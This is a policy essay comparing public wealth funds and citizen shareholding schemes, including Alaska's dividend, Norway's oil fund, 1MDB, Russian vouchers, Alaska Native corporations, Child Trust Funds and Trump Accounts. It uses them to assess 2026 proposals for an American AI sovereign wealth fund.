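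Since 2020, legislators also seem to have approved larger dividends in election years, according to Brooks (2025) in *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*. The average was $2,062 in 2022, 2024 and 2026, and $1,142 in 2021, 2023 and 2025. Much of that gap comes from 2022, when a jump in oil prices raised state revenue, and the 2020 dividend was small even though it was an election year. But the pattern held in 2024 and 2026, and both payments included an extra sum for "energy relief". Before 2016, a formula set the amount, so legislators could not time it to elections.

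The dividend now competes with the state's own budget for the fund's money. According to Brooks, the fund pays for 50–60% of state operations in an ordinary year. A dividend of $3,900 for some 625,000 people would cost about $2.4 billion, or three fifths of the $4 billion or so that the state takes from the fund each year. Legislators would have to close schools or raise taxes to pay it, and Alaska has neither an income tax nor a state sales tax.

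Cutting the dividend works like a tax that takes the same amount from everyone. The $2,900 gap between the governor's proposal and the 2025 payment is 14.5% of a $20,000 income but less than 1% of a $400,000 income. Oil companies pay none of it. Voters rejected a cut in 1999, when the campaign presented the choice openly. After 2016 the legislature cut the dividend each year in late budget negotiations, without asking voters.

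In June 2026 Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed replacing the dividend with a single payment of $10,000. KYUK's *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (2026) put the cost at about $6.2 billion, roughly what would remain in the part of the fund that legislators can spend. At a 5% interest rate, $10,000 today is worth about fourteen years of $1,000 dividends. Older residents might gain from the exchange, but children would probably lose, and people born later would get nothing.

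### What a withdrawal rule can do

A withdrawal rule limits how much a state may take out of a fund each year. Alaska adopted one in 2018 that allowed withdrawals of 5.25% of the fund's average value over five years, falling to 5% from July 2021. Averaging reduces the effect of market falls on the budget. If a fund stands at 100 for four years and then drops to 80, its five-year average drops only to 96, and the permitted withdrawal at 5% falls from 5 to 4.8.

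How long a fund lasts depends on the gap between its return and its withdrawal rate. A fund that earns 4% a year after inflation and pays out 5% shrinks by about 1.2% a year, so it loses 30% of its real value in thirty years. If it pays out 3%, it grows by 30% over the same period. Alaska's fund aims for a return of 5% above inflation, which would make its withdrawal rule just about sustainable, and it has slightly exceeded that target over the past ten years.

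The 2018 law protected the fund's total value but not the recipients' dividends. Representative Neal Foster, who supported the law, said it left the split between dividends and government spending to future legislatures, according to Alaska Public Media (2018). With the total withdrawal fixed at 5%, each dollar spent on dividends left one less for services. The Alaska Department of Law advised in *SB 26* (2018) that the law's limits guide later legislatures but can't bind them. In March 2026, a Senate committee introduced the Alaska Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 274* (2026), which would replace the 5% with a percentage for each year.

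Because the constitution protects the principal from being spent, all spending comes from a separate earnings reserve. At the end of 2025, the reserve held $12.5 billion and the principal held $73.8 billion. The state needed $5.6 billion of the reserve by July 2026 for the next withdrawal and to top up the principal against inflation. A few bad years could empty the reserve and leave the state unable to pay teachers or dividends, despite the savings in the principal. The constitution doesn't require anyone to maintain the principal's purchasing power, so the inflation top-up needs a vote every year.

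According to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026), Alaskans lose their dividend for any year in which they are sentenced or imprisoned for a felony. Since September 2026, those whose convictions were later thrown out can ask for the dividends they missed.

### Norway's fund and the 3% guideline

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the Oil Fund, held about $2.1 trillion in late 2025 and pays no dividend. The state taxes oil profits at 78% and owns stakes in oil fields and in the oil company Equinor. Companies can deduct their costs, so the tax falls mostly on rent. All the state's oil income goes into the fund, which received its first deposit in 1996.

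Money leaves the fund only when parliament votes for it in the budget, to cover the gap between the state's spending and its non-oil income. Voters can therefore see in a single figure how much oil money the government is using. Under a guideline in place since 2001, this figure should, over time, match the fund's expected return after inflation. Politicians first estimated that return at 4% and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The withdrawals now pay for roughly a quarter of the state budget.

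Norway's 3% spending guideline isn't binding, and its constitution doesn't protect the fund's principal, so a simple majority in parliament could spend the whole fund. Governments spent more than 3% in 2020, during the pandemic, and have mostly spent less since. The rule seems to hold because the main parties agreed to it and any breach is easy to see. Norway has relied on habit and published figures to protect the principal and limit withdrawals, while Alaska has much stronger legal protection for its principal.

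Norwegians also have fewer reasons to fight over how the fund invests. The fund is allowed to invest only abroad, so a struggling Norwegian shipyard can't lobby it to buy its shares. It holds shares in more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries, usually a percent or two of each, which is too little to run them.

Norway's fund holds $2.1 trillion for about 5.6 million people, so withdrawing 3% a year would provide roughly $11,000 each, close to the $12,000 for each adult in Nayebi's calculations. Alaska's fund is worth about $116,000 a resident, and its 5% annual withdrawal comes to about $5,800, of which residents now get $1,200. To pay every American adult a living income of $12,000 a year at a 5% withdrawal rate, a fund would need about $65 trillion, roughly the value of all the companies on the US stock market.

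### Norway's dispute over what it may own

Since 2004 an independent Council on Ethics has advised on which companies Norway's wealth fund shouldn't own, such as those that contribute to serious abuses or make nuclear weapons. In 2025 this role brought the fund into Norway's argument over Gaza. Critics attacked its stakes in Israeli companies, and it sold some of them. It also dropped the American machinery maker Caterpillar, and the US State Department disapproved of that decision, the pensions magazine IPE reported.

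The council's next recommendations might have been much more expensive. Links to Israel's war could have forced the fund to sell its shares in Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech* (2025). If such companies made up 15% of the fund and returned 10 percentage points more than its other holdings in a year, excluding them would lower the fund's return by 1.5 percentage points, or about $31 billion.

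On 4 November 2025, Norway's parliament voted 85 to 17 to suspend the exclusions while a committee reviewed the rules. The Labour government relied on votes from the conservative opposition. ICAN Norway, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, objects in its timeline *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?* that parliament skipped its usual committee stage. Under the interim rules, the Council on Ethics passes information to Norges Bank, the central bank, which manages the fund, but "no longer provides advice on observation or exclusion", according to the council's *Annual Report 2025*.

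On 15 October 2026, the committee proposed that the council keep assessing companies but that Norges Bank decide what to do about them. The bank would normally try to influence a company before selling its shares. The fund could also invest in nuclear weapons producers based in allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) adds that the fund would still publish its exclusions and the reasons for them.

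The left reacted angrily. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (News in English, 2026) reports that a Green politician called the nuclear proposal "completely crazy", while the right-wing Progress Party welcomed it and said the fund shouldn't be an instrument of foreign policy. Labour needs the Greens to pass its budget. The prime minister said the government would take a position after a public consultation.

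Nobody in this dispute accused the managers of stealing, and no party proposed to raid the fund, so by those standards its defences worked. But owning shares was itself political, because either keeping or selling Caterpillar would have offended somebody. Choosing only on financial grounds is a political choice too, and it usually favours the largest companies. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* interprets the pause as a sign that a large enough company is safe from divestment whatever it does. The government would answer that the fund exists to pay for pensions and schools, and that foreign policy should be conducted by other means.

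The companies central to this dispute include leading AI developers. A fund that owned one or two percent of each was already reluctant to apply its own ethical rules to them.

### Malaysia, Libya, Mongolia and Iran

The Malaysian government set up 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB) in 2009, supposedly to invest for the country's development, but much of the money disappeared. The fund had little capital and borrowed billions, including $6.5 billion in bonds that Goldman Sachs arranged in 2012 and 2013. The US Justice Department alleged that officials and their associates diverted about $4.5 billion. About $680 million reached the personal bank accounts of the prime minister, Najib Razak, shortly before the 2013 election.

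Prime Minister Najib Razak was also Malaysia's finance minister and chaired 1MDB's board of advisers, and the company's rules required his written approval for major decisions. When investigators got close in 2015, he replaced the attorney general. The government later classified the auditor general's report as an official secret. Nobody at 1MDB could refuse the prime minister. A withdrawal rule wouldn't have helped, because the money came in as debt and left disguised as investments. Voters removed Najib in 2018 and he went to prison in 2022, but taxpayers still had to repay the bonds.

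Muammar Gaddafi's government founded the Libyan Investment Authority in 2006 and gave it tens of billions of dollars in oil money, but the fund had few people who knew how to invest it. In 2008 the fund put about $1.2 billion into complicated trades with Goldman Sachs, which were worthless by 2011. The fund sued, claiming that the bank had exploited its inexperience, and lost in a London court in 2016. Another bank, Société Générale, paid the fund €963 million to settle a case over trades that allegedly involved bribes.

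Libya's fund lacked two safeguards, qualified managers who didn't owe their posts to the ruling circle and published accounts that would have shown the losses early. After Gaddafi fell in 2011, rival governments appointed rival chairmen, and judges in London spent years considering who could speak for the fund. A fund's internal rules are of little use when nobody agrees which government owns it, and most of the money stayed in place because the United Nations had frozen it.

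Mongolia's Human Development Fund failed without large-scale theft. Before the 2008 election, one main party promised every citizen a million tugriks (then a little under $900) from mining, and the other raised the offer to 1.5 million. Parliament created the fund in 2009, and by 2011 it was paying everyone 21,000 tugriks a month, about $17. The mines weren't yet producing enough to pay for this, so the government drew on a $250 million advance from Chalco, a Chinese aluminium company, for coal that a state company hadn't yet mined.

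The universal payments ended soon after the 2012 election, and the coal company spent years working off the advance. Mongolia had no rule requiring its fund to save before it spent, so politicians could promise money that didn't exist yet, and each party had a reason to promise more than its rivals. In Alaska a politician can promise a bigger cheque but can't spend the fund's principal, and the money has to come from the same limited income that helps fund schools. Apart from the payments, Mongolian politicians promised people shares in the coal company.

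Iran paid cash to nearly its whole population without having a dividend fund. In December 2010 it cut its subsidies, which sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, and in return it gave over 70 million people 455,000 rials each a month. That was about $45 at the official exchange rate and more than a quarter of a typical household's income per head.

Iran's payment stayed the same for more than eleven years while prices rose roughly tenfold. At 25% inflation, close to the country's average, a fixed payment loses half its value in about three years and nine tenths in about ten. Inflation shrank the programme, which the government had failed to do openly. In 2014 it asked better-off people to give up the payment, but more than 70 million people signed up to keep it.

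The payments lacked an obvious safeguard, a link to prices like the one in US Social Security. Indexing them would have widened the gap between their cost and what the state gained from higher energy prices. The state already covered part of that gap by borrowing from the central bank, which added to inflation. The government also let inflation erode the new energy prices that were supposed to fund the payments. An indexed payment needs a source of income that also rises with prices, such as the returns on a fund of foreign shares.

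### What governance scores measure

Two sets of standards are meant to separate funds like Norway's from funds like Libya's. The Santiago Principles are 24 voluntary guidelines that 26 countries with sovereign wealth funds agreed on in 2008, with help from the International Monetary Fund. At the time, funds from Asia and the Gulf were buying stakes in Western banks, and politicians in the United States and Europe feared that foreign governments would use these investments for political ends. Under the principles, funds should therefore invest on economic and financial grounds, explain their legal basis and purpose, separate the roles of owner and manager, and disclose their rules on deposits and withdrawals.

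The Santiago Principles were mainly meant to reassure the countries that receive sovereign wealth funds' investments. They don't say how much of a fund's income its own citizens should get. Members of the funds' international forum mostly assess their own compliance, and a fund can follow the principles without publishing its full accounts. Libya helped draft them in the same year that its fund made its disputed trades with Goldman Sachs.

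Edwin Truman, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, built a stricter measure. It scores each fund out of 100, using 33 questions about its structure, governance, transparency and accountability, and behaviour. The questions include whether a fund states how it may use its earnings, whether it publishes independent audits, and whether it has ethical guidelines. Truman relied on public information, so a fund that doesn't publish its rules scores badly even if it follows them. Norway's fund has scored at or near the top, and Libya's had some of the lowest scores in early editions.

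A low score is a useful warning, because theft is easier when a fund publishes nothing. A high score is less useful for predicting what will happen. Alaska also scores well, and deserves to, since anyone can look up what the fund owns and what each dividend was. But the scoreboard doesn't measure whether the legislature follows its own dividend formula. Governments can also suspend a fund's rules, as Norway did with its ethical guidelines.

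Angola's case is a more serious warning about relying on transparency scores. In 2015 the Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute, a research firm, gave the country's fund 8 out of 10 for transparency while the president's son was running it. In 2018 a new president removed him, and the fund went to court to recover about $3 billion that it had placed with a company run by the son's business associate. A high score depends mostly on paperwork, which a well-advised fund can produce quickly.

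A fair test of these scores would record them before anyone knew how the funds would behave, then count the later thefts, losses and broken rules. With about sixty funds and few known scandals, the test could detect only a strong effect. Countries with honest courts and a free press also tend to have funds with high scores, so the test would have trouble separating the effect of a fund's rules from the effect of its country's institutions.

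### What the successful funds had in common

The case histories also make it hard to separate the effects of a fund's design from those of the institutions around it. Norway had a long-established parliament and a capable civil service before anyone found oil there in 1969. Alaska had courts that could settle a dispute between a governor and legislators, with the U.S. Supreme Court above them. Both might have managed their oil money reasonably well under several designs, while Libya might have lost money under even the best of them.

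Alberta's experience suggests that strong institutions alone don't make a government save, and that a fund's design still matters. The Canadian province, like Alaska, is a rich democracy with independent courts, and both set up their funds in 1976. But no constitutional clause required Alberta to save. Its government stopped regular deposits to its Heritage Fund in 1987 and spent most of the fund's income. By 2025 the fund held about C$30 billion, while Alaska's held more than $80 billion. One pair of cases can't prove much, since Alberta also used oil money to keep taxes low, which its voters may have preferred.

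Alaska was already a democracy when its oil money came, and its residents' main leverage over their dividend is the vote. Voters defeated a proposal put openly to them in 1999, but they have not been able to restore the dividend, which the legislature sets alongside competing spending in the budget.

Alaska and Norway invested their oil income in small shares of thousands of companies, most of which they don't regulate. An American fund for AI wealth, such as the one in Senator Sanders's bill, would depend on the profits of companies that the same government is supposed to supervise. If people lived on its dividends, a safety rule that cut AI profits by a fifth could cut their income by nearly as much, and they might join the companies in opposing the rule. Norway's solution of selling what it has at home and investing widely abroad would work less well if most income everywhere came from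 AI, because there would be little else to buy.

No public wealth fund has yet had to support people who had no other income. Alaskans lost half their dividend in 2016 but kept their wages, so the cut was unpopular but most families could absorb it. A government that halved the only income of most voters would face much more anger, and those voters might run out of money before the next election.

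## Case histories of shares given to citizens

Governor Walker was able to halve Alaska's dividend with a veto because the money belonged to the state until the state paid it out. If each resident had owned a share of the fund, he would have had to confiscate it. Several governments have given people assets, and later governments have mostly not taken them back. But many owners sold their assets cheaply or found that someone else controlled them.

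### Russia's vouchers

In October 1992 Russia began offering each of its roughly 150 million people a privatisation voucher for 25 rubles, about 5 cents. By the end of January 1993 people had collected almost 97% of the vouchers. Owners could exchange a voucher for shares in a state company at an auction, hand it to an investment fund, or sell it for cash.

In Russia's privatization, employees got a better offer than the general public. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who helped design the programme, explain in *Privatizing Russia* (1993) that managers and workers already controlled the firms in practice and had allies in parliament, so the reformers offered them shares in return for their support. In 78% of firms, the staff chose an option that gave them 51% of the votes for 1.7 times the July 1992 book value of the assets, which was very little after months of high inflation. The public could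 bid for only about a fifth of the average firm, so most of the value had gone to insiders before the first auction.

The auctions put very low values on Russian industry. The average auction sold 22% of a firm with 1,300 employees for about 5,300 vouchers. A voucher cost less than $10, so the whole firm was worth under $250,000. American manufacturers were worth about $100,000 per employee and Russian ones about $100. Boycko and colleagues think the poor state of Russian firms explains a tenfold part of this thousandfold gap, and that the remaining hundredfold reflects fear that employees, managers and the government would take about 99% of what belonged to shareholders.

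Poor people had a further reason to sell. Suppose a share will pay 10 a year. A buyer who accepts a 5% return will pay up to 200 for it, but a family so short of cash that it would borrow at 50% a year values it at only 20. The family gains by selling at any price above 20, so the buyer can get the share for much less than 200. Prices in Russia rose about 26-fold in 1992, which left many families that short of cash.

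By June 1994, as Russia's voucher privatization programme ended, 30% of Russians had sold their vouchers, 12% had given them away and 12% had done nothing with them, according to a poll in The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization*. Only about 46% had invested their vouchers, some in unlicensed funds whose directors disappeared with the proceeds.

Meanwhile, insiders gained control. Two small surveys of managers, covering 55 firms, found that managers and workers held 61–70% of the shares on average. Managers bought more shares at the auctions and from their own workers, sometimes with loans from the company, and often persuaded workers to let them vote the shares the workers kept. The managers of one Moscow hotel tried to keep its auction price down by disguising its name, but failed. *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, a survey of 148 of the investment funds by Frydman,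 Pistor and Rapaczynski, found that the funds had little influence over the firms whose shares they held.

The vouchers may still have helped the politicians who issued them. Boycko and colleagues present evidence that privatisation helped President Boris Yeltsin win a referendum in April 1993, three months after people collected their vouchers. A year later, The Moscow Times reported that Russians widely considered the programme a failure.

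The most notorious deals came afterwards, in late 1995, when the government borrowed from a few banks and gave them shares in large state companies, including oil producers, as security. It never repaid the loans, and the banks sold the shares, mostly to their own affiliates. They could not sell until September 1996, after a presidential election, so their owners had good reason to help Yeltsin win.

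Many people blame these "loans for shares" deals for the rise of the oligarchs, the tycoons who controlled a substantial share of the economy, according to *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2006). *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010) agrees that the deals looked corrupt but finds that they involved a small part of the market and explain little of the growth in inequality. The biggest winners were Soviet-era managers. If that is right, a government that wanted to protect its citizens' shares would have to worry about thousands of ordinary purchases as much as a few scandalous auctions.

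### Czech investment funds

Czechoslovakia charged about $35 for its vouchers, partly to discourage people with little interest. At first the fee deterred most people, and fewer than a million had signed up by the end of 1991, according to *Market with Vouchers and Investment Funds*. In mid-January 1992 the Harvard funds, a private venture with no link to the university, promised to buy back their customers' shares for about ten times the fee. Other funds copied the promise, and more than eight million people eventually registered.

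Most voucher holders left the choice of companies to investment funds, which collected 72% of all voucher points in the first round, according to *Investment Privatization*. More than 800,000 Czechs gave their points to the Harvard funds, whose founder, Viktor Kožený, came to control about 15% of the Prague stock exchange (IR Impact, *Governance Czech-Up*, 1996). The law barred any fund from owning more than 20% of a company but set no limit for individuals, so Kožený teamed up with an American investor, and together they acquired controlling stakes in around eight companies.

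A fund manager could gain more by draining a company than by improving it. Suppose a fund owns 10% of a company and its manager earns a yearly fee of 2% of the fund's value. If the manager makes the company worth 100 more, the fund gains 10 and the manager gets 0.2 a year. If he instead has the company pay 10 too much to a supplier he secretly owns, he keeps the whole 10. Czechs called this "tunnelling". A Czech court later convicted Kožený, in his absence, of defrauding the Harvard funds' shareholders.

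Researchers disagree about how common tunnelling was. *Investment Funds in Mass Privatization*, a study of Russia and the Czech Republic, found that funds either failed to make their holdings more valuable or kept the gains, and that dividends were extremely low. Šuterová (2020), in *Institutional Investors in the Czech Voucher Privatisation*, used a standard model of share returns and concluded that tunnelling was less extensive than people believe. But that method compares each fund with the market, so it could miss theft widespread enough to lower the whole market.

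In some of its better firms, Estonia first sold a controlling stake to one investor and then offered the public a minority stake for vouchers. A World Bank evaluation suggests that this made voucher holders' shares more likely to keep their value, because the company had an owner with a reason to look after it. Citizens would have no control under this design and would depend on courts to stop the main owner from cheating them.

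### Shares that Alaska Natives cannot sell

In 1971 the United States settled Native land claims in Alaska with nearly $1 billion and 44 million acres. The money and land went to new corporations owned by Alaska Natives, 12 of them regional and more than 200 based in villages. Each person who enrolled received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and villagers received another 100 in a village corporation, according to a Government of Canada publication. To qualify, people had to be alive on 18 December 1971 and have at least one-quarter Native ancestry, according to *Issuing New Stock* (Blair 2016).

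Owners couldn't sell these shares or borrow against them, and creditors couldn't seize them, even in bankruptcy. The ban was due to last twenty years. According to a 1987 White House file in the Reagan Library, the law had assured shareholders that they could sell at fair value from 1991.

As that date approached, Native leaders feared that outsiders would buy up the companies and, with them, the land. The U.S. Congress changed the rules three years early with *Public Law 100-241* (1988), which lets each corporation's shareholders decide when the ban ends. People who are neither Natives nor descendants of Natives can inherit the shares but can't vote them. The law also protected undeveloped land from taxes and creditors, as *ANCSA at 35* (2007) describes.

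More than fifty years after the settlement, Alaska Natives and their descendants still control the corporations, whereas Russian insiders took over most firms within about two years. But the ban on sales doesn't guarantee an income. Some corporations lost a lot of money in their early years, and the Bering Straits regional corporation filed for bankruptcy in 1986. Today the Arctic Slope corporation, which has oil on its land, can pay thousands of dollars a year on 100 shares, while some village corporations pay little or nothing. The 1971 act narrows the gaps by making regional corporations share 70% of their income from timber and minerals with one another.

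The ban also created a dispute between generations. People born after the cut-off date own shares only if they inherit them, receive them as a gift, or get new ones from their corporation. Alaska Public Media's *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes a man named Gatten who had 10 shares from his mother. His village corporation in Utqiagvik had made its original shareholders eligible for housing plots, but he didn't qualify.

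Only about a dozen of some 200 corporations had issued shares to younger people by then. Dilution explains much of the reluctance. If a corporation pays $10 million to 5,000 people with 100 shares each, everyone gets $2,000. If it then gives 100 shares to each of 5,000 descendants, the same $10 million pays everyone $1,000. The existing shareholders, who would lose half their dividend, vote on the change, and their only reason to approve it is affection for their children and grandchildren.

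Inheritance also makes holdings unequal. A person with four children might leave 25 shares to each, while an only child would inherit all 100. The law lets a corporation issue new shares that expire when the owner dies, so that each generation can start equal. An AI scheme that gave shares only to people alive on a certain day would run into the same dispute within twenty years.

### Britain's Child Trust Fund

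Britain's Labour government launched the Child Trust Fund in 2005 for children born from September 2002. The state normally paid £250 into an account for each child, with more for poorer families and a second payment at age 7. The money became the child's at 18. If parents didn't open an account, the tax office opened one for them, and these made up 28% of all accounts, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Child Trust Funds* (2023).

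A new government took office in May 2010 and wanted to cut spending. It reduced the payments that August and stopped them in January 2011, and children born after 2 January 2011 got no account. But it left the existing accounts, about 6.3 million of them, alone.

The government had clear reasons to end future payments but leave existing accounts alone. Nobody had yet promised anything to children who weren't born, and their future parents had no reason to organise. The existing accounts legally belonged to particular children, and dozens of banks and other firms held the money, so taking it back would have required a law to confiscate children's savings. Future payments had no such protection, and children who already had accounts but hadn't reached 7 lost their second payment.

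Accounts that people own can still be vulnerable if they are large enough. In 2010 Hungary told people with compulsory private pension accounts that they would lose future state pension rights unless they moved their savings to the state. About 97% of them did, and the government gained roughly $14 billion. The Child Trust Funds were worth a couple of thousand pounds each, so they were hardly worth fighting over. An account large enough to live on would tempt a government far more, though its owners would also defend it harder.

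Many young people didn't claim their Child Trust Fund money when they turned 18. In April 2021, seven months after the first accounts matured, 145,000 of the 320,000 owners who had turned 18, or 45%, hadn't claimed. By April 2026, about 827,000 of 3.78 million, or 22%, hadn't claimed, with an average of £2,310 in each account, according to tax office figures in Yurday's *How to find a Child Trust Fund* (2026). Some owners may have chosen to leave the money invested. In June 2026 the government set up a taskforce to trace the rest, according to HM Treasury's *Government steps up drive to reconnect young people* (2026).

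Other people earn money from these forgotten accounts without stealing them. The National Audit Office estimated that the firms holding them could be collecting up to £100 million a year in charges. Yurday reports that some people have paid £400 to companies that trace lost accounts, although the government does it for free.

### Trump Accounts

The United States passed a similar scheme in July 2025 and opened it a year later. Any child under 18 with a Social Security number can have a Trump Account, but the government's one-time payment of $1,000 goes only to US citizens born from 2025 to 2028. Those years almost exactly match President Trump's second term, so the grants will end unless a later government extends them.

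American parents have to apply for an account, whereas the British tax office opened accounts for children whose parents didn't. By July 2026 more than 6 million children had signed up, and 1.4 million of them qualified for the $1,000, according to *Trump cheers Gwynne Shotwell* (Osmonbekov, 2026). About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, so perhaps a quarter of the eligible children born by then had an account. The rest can still join, but children whose parents struggle with forms are most likely to miss out.

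The investment rules are stricter than Britain's. The White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* explains that the money may go only into funds that track the broad US stock market and charge no more than 0.10% a year. Over 18 years, a 0.10% annual fee takes less than 2% of the money, while the 1.5% that standard British accounts could charge takes about 24%. The index rule also prevents fund managers from putting children's money into a friend's company, as a Czech fund manager could.

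These accounts give children very little say over companies, because the firms that run index funds usually cast the votes that go with the shares. On Trammell and Ho's scale of control, the accounts therefore rank below a scheme in which citizens vote their own shares.

Trump Accounts could also widen the gap between rich and poor children, because families and others can add up to $5,000 a year. If the money grows by 5% a year after inflation, the government's $1,000 becomes about $2,400 by age 18, while an account that also receives $5,000 every year reaches about $143,000. The White House claims a fully funded account could hold $1.9 million by age 28, but that would require returns far above the stock market's long-run average. Even so, the government's payment is new wealth for many families. The poorer half of US households owned about 1% of stocks in 2022 (Beaty 2025, *Michael and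 Susan Dell believe their $6.25 billion donation for 'Trump Accounts'*).

Private donors can also add money and choose who gets it, though charities must give to everyone in a "qualified class", such as all children born in one year or living in one state. Computer billionaire Michael Dell and his wife Susan promised $250 each to 25 million children aged 10 or under in ZIP codes where the median income is below $150,000. In July 2026 Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, and her husband announced a gift of SpaceX stock, which Trump valued at $325 million. It is for children aged 11 to 17 in poorer areas, with "a bit more emphasis" on those near the couple's home in central Texas. Dell put the number of recipients at 2 million, which would mean about $160 each. The accounts can hold only index funds, so presumably somebody has to sell the SpaceX shares first. The same rule would affect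 proposals to put AI company shares in the accounts.

The class rule stops a donor from rewarding particular families, which removes the crudest form of clientelism. A donor can still favour a town, and children elsewhere have no right to complain. The gifts also let donors please the president, who thanked Shotwell publicly and had said he thought Elon Musk would give too. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Highlights Corporate and Philanthropic Commitments Announced Following the Trump Accounts Summit* lists Nvidia and several large banks, all of which need things from the government. There is no evidence that any of them got a favour in return, but a programme that relied on such gifts would give its donors leverage.

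### The price of a ban on selling

If people can sell their shares, the poor will sell first, for the same reason Russian families did. Those who keep their shares suffer too. Someone who buys up 51% of a company and diverts 100 of its profits to his own business gives up 51 in dividends and gains 100, while the remaining shareholders lose the other 49. Each seller considered only their own sale, so even a sensible decision to sell can harm the other shareholders.

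A ban on selling prevents this, which is why Growiec and colleagues require holdings that people can't transfer. But it also makes ownership much less useful. An owner who falls ill can't raise money from the shares, and one who dislikes how the company is run can't sell out. Alaska Natives who had looked forward to selling in 1991 could do so only if a majority of their fellow shareholders agreed to allow it.

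Trump Accounts prevent owners from cashing out only until age 18. Withdrawals after that usually incur a 10% extra tax until the owner is nearly 60, unless the money is for a first home or higher education. A young person with no wage might still empty the account within months. The account would also hold far too little to live on. An income of $12,000 a year at a 5% withdrawal rate requires $240,000, about a hundred times what the government's $1,000 deposit would have grown to by age 18.

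People without wages would have more reason to sell their shares in an emergency and more to lose by selling, so the case for banning sales grows as work disappears. A less severe rule might let people spend their dividends freely, and perhaps swap one diversified fund for another, but never cash out the holding itself. Somebody would still have to keep a register of owners, handle births and deaths, and block forbidden sales. In Alaska the corporations do much of this themselves, under a federal law that Congress can change. A national scheme would probably give the job to a government agency, which could freeze an account as easily as it could block a sale. Owners would then need courts willing to rule against the government, as people receiving cash payments would.

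## Bills, company offers and lobbying over AI wealth

By the summer of 2026, a democratic socialist senator, a Republican president and the head of OpenAI had all argued that the American public should own part of the country's AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of every large AI company, while OpenAI has reportedly offered 5% of itself. No fund to hold these shares existed by December 2026, so there is no record of how one would hold up over the years. But some of the proposals are detailed enough to check who would control the shares and who could stop the payments.

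### The Sanders bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would require any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI to pay a tax equal to half its shares. The bill covers data centres, the chips and computers inside them, advanced robots, and models trained with at least $10^{25}$ calculations. Covering both hardware and models is sensible, because Growiec and colleagues expect chips and robots to earn most of the income in the long run, while Wossnig expects the owners of trained models to. Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone $1,000 a month* (2026) points out that the tax would also apply to companies that lose money, because the threshold counts gross receipts.

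Companies would pay in newly issued shares. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that opposes the bill, explains in *An End to AI Competition* that a company with 100 shares would create 100 more and give them to the Treasury. Existing owners would keep all their shares, but someone who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the company would owe the fund a matching share for every share it issued later, including those it gives to staff. Suppose a company is worth 100, with private owners and the fund holding 50 each. New investors then put in 10 in return for shares worth 10. The company is now worth 110, and the fund's half is worth 55. The new investors hold 10, which leaves 45 for the earlier private owners, a loss of 5, or half the amount raised. A company that relies on new investment would face this problem each time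 it raised money and might borrow instead.

Companies would also have reason to lobby over the definitions. If a company worth $10 billion persuaded officials that its business didn't count as AI, it would save its owners $5 billion. The Treasury would revise the $10^{25}$ figure every year to keep up with better training methods. Voters pay little attention to technical decisions like these, just as they paid little attention to the tariff exemptions, which well-connected companies were more likely to get.

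Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint them with the Senate's approval, but only from lists of names. The Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for four seats, including the chair, and the Speaker of the House would do so for the other three. The minority party would have a right only to be consulted, and only on five of the seats, although *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, calls the names bipartisan. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, but the other three could be independents who usually side with it, as Sanders does with the Democrats.

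The bill would give commissioners five-year terms without staggering them. If all seven took office together, their terms would also end together, and the party then in power could replace the whole commission. A president could remove a commissioner early only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members of the Federal Trade Commission had the same protection, but President Trump dismissed two of them in 2025.

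Under the conflict-of-interest rules, commissioners couldn't own shares in the companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years after leaving the commission. The commission would also have to publish its votes every quarter.

### Where the $1,000 would come from

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of some 342 million people. That payment is about a twelfth of the $12,000-a-year basic income in Nayebi's calculations.

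But the bill doesn't guarantee that anyone would get a cheque. The 5% is only "authorized to be appropriated", so Congress would have to pass another law each year to spend it. Congress could also choose to spend it on health care, education or housing. Alaskans have been in much the same position since 2016, when their dividend began to compete with the rest of the state budget. The bill lists Alaska's last four dividends as a precedent but doesn't explain why they fell.

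Raising the cash is a bigger problem. The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

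Even profitable companies would struggle to pay enough. The fund would own half of companies worth $14 trillion, and the private owners of the other half would get the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to give the fund $350 billion. All S&P 500 companies together paid about $630 billion in 2024. The commission could use its votes to press for higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest. If they still paid too little, Congress would have to shrink the payment or find the money elsewhere.

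The bill bases the payout on the fund's average value over a single year, so a fall in share prices would soon reduce the payment too. If prices fell by 40% and stayed there, the fund would be worth $4.2 trillion, and 5% of that would pay about $610 a head. Averaging over five years, as Alaska does, would allow a payment of about $940 in the first full year after the fall. A fall of this size is plausible. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that an index of chip companies had lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

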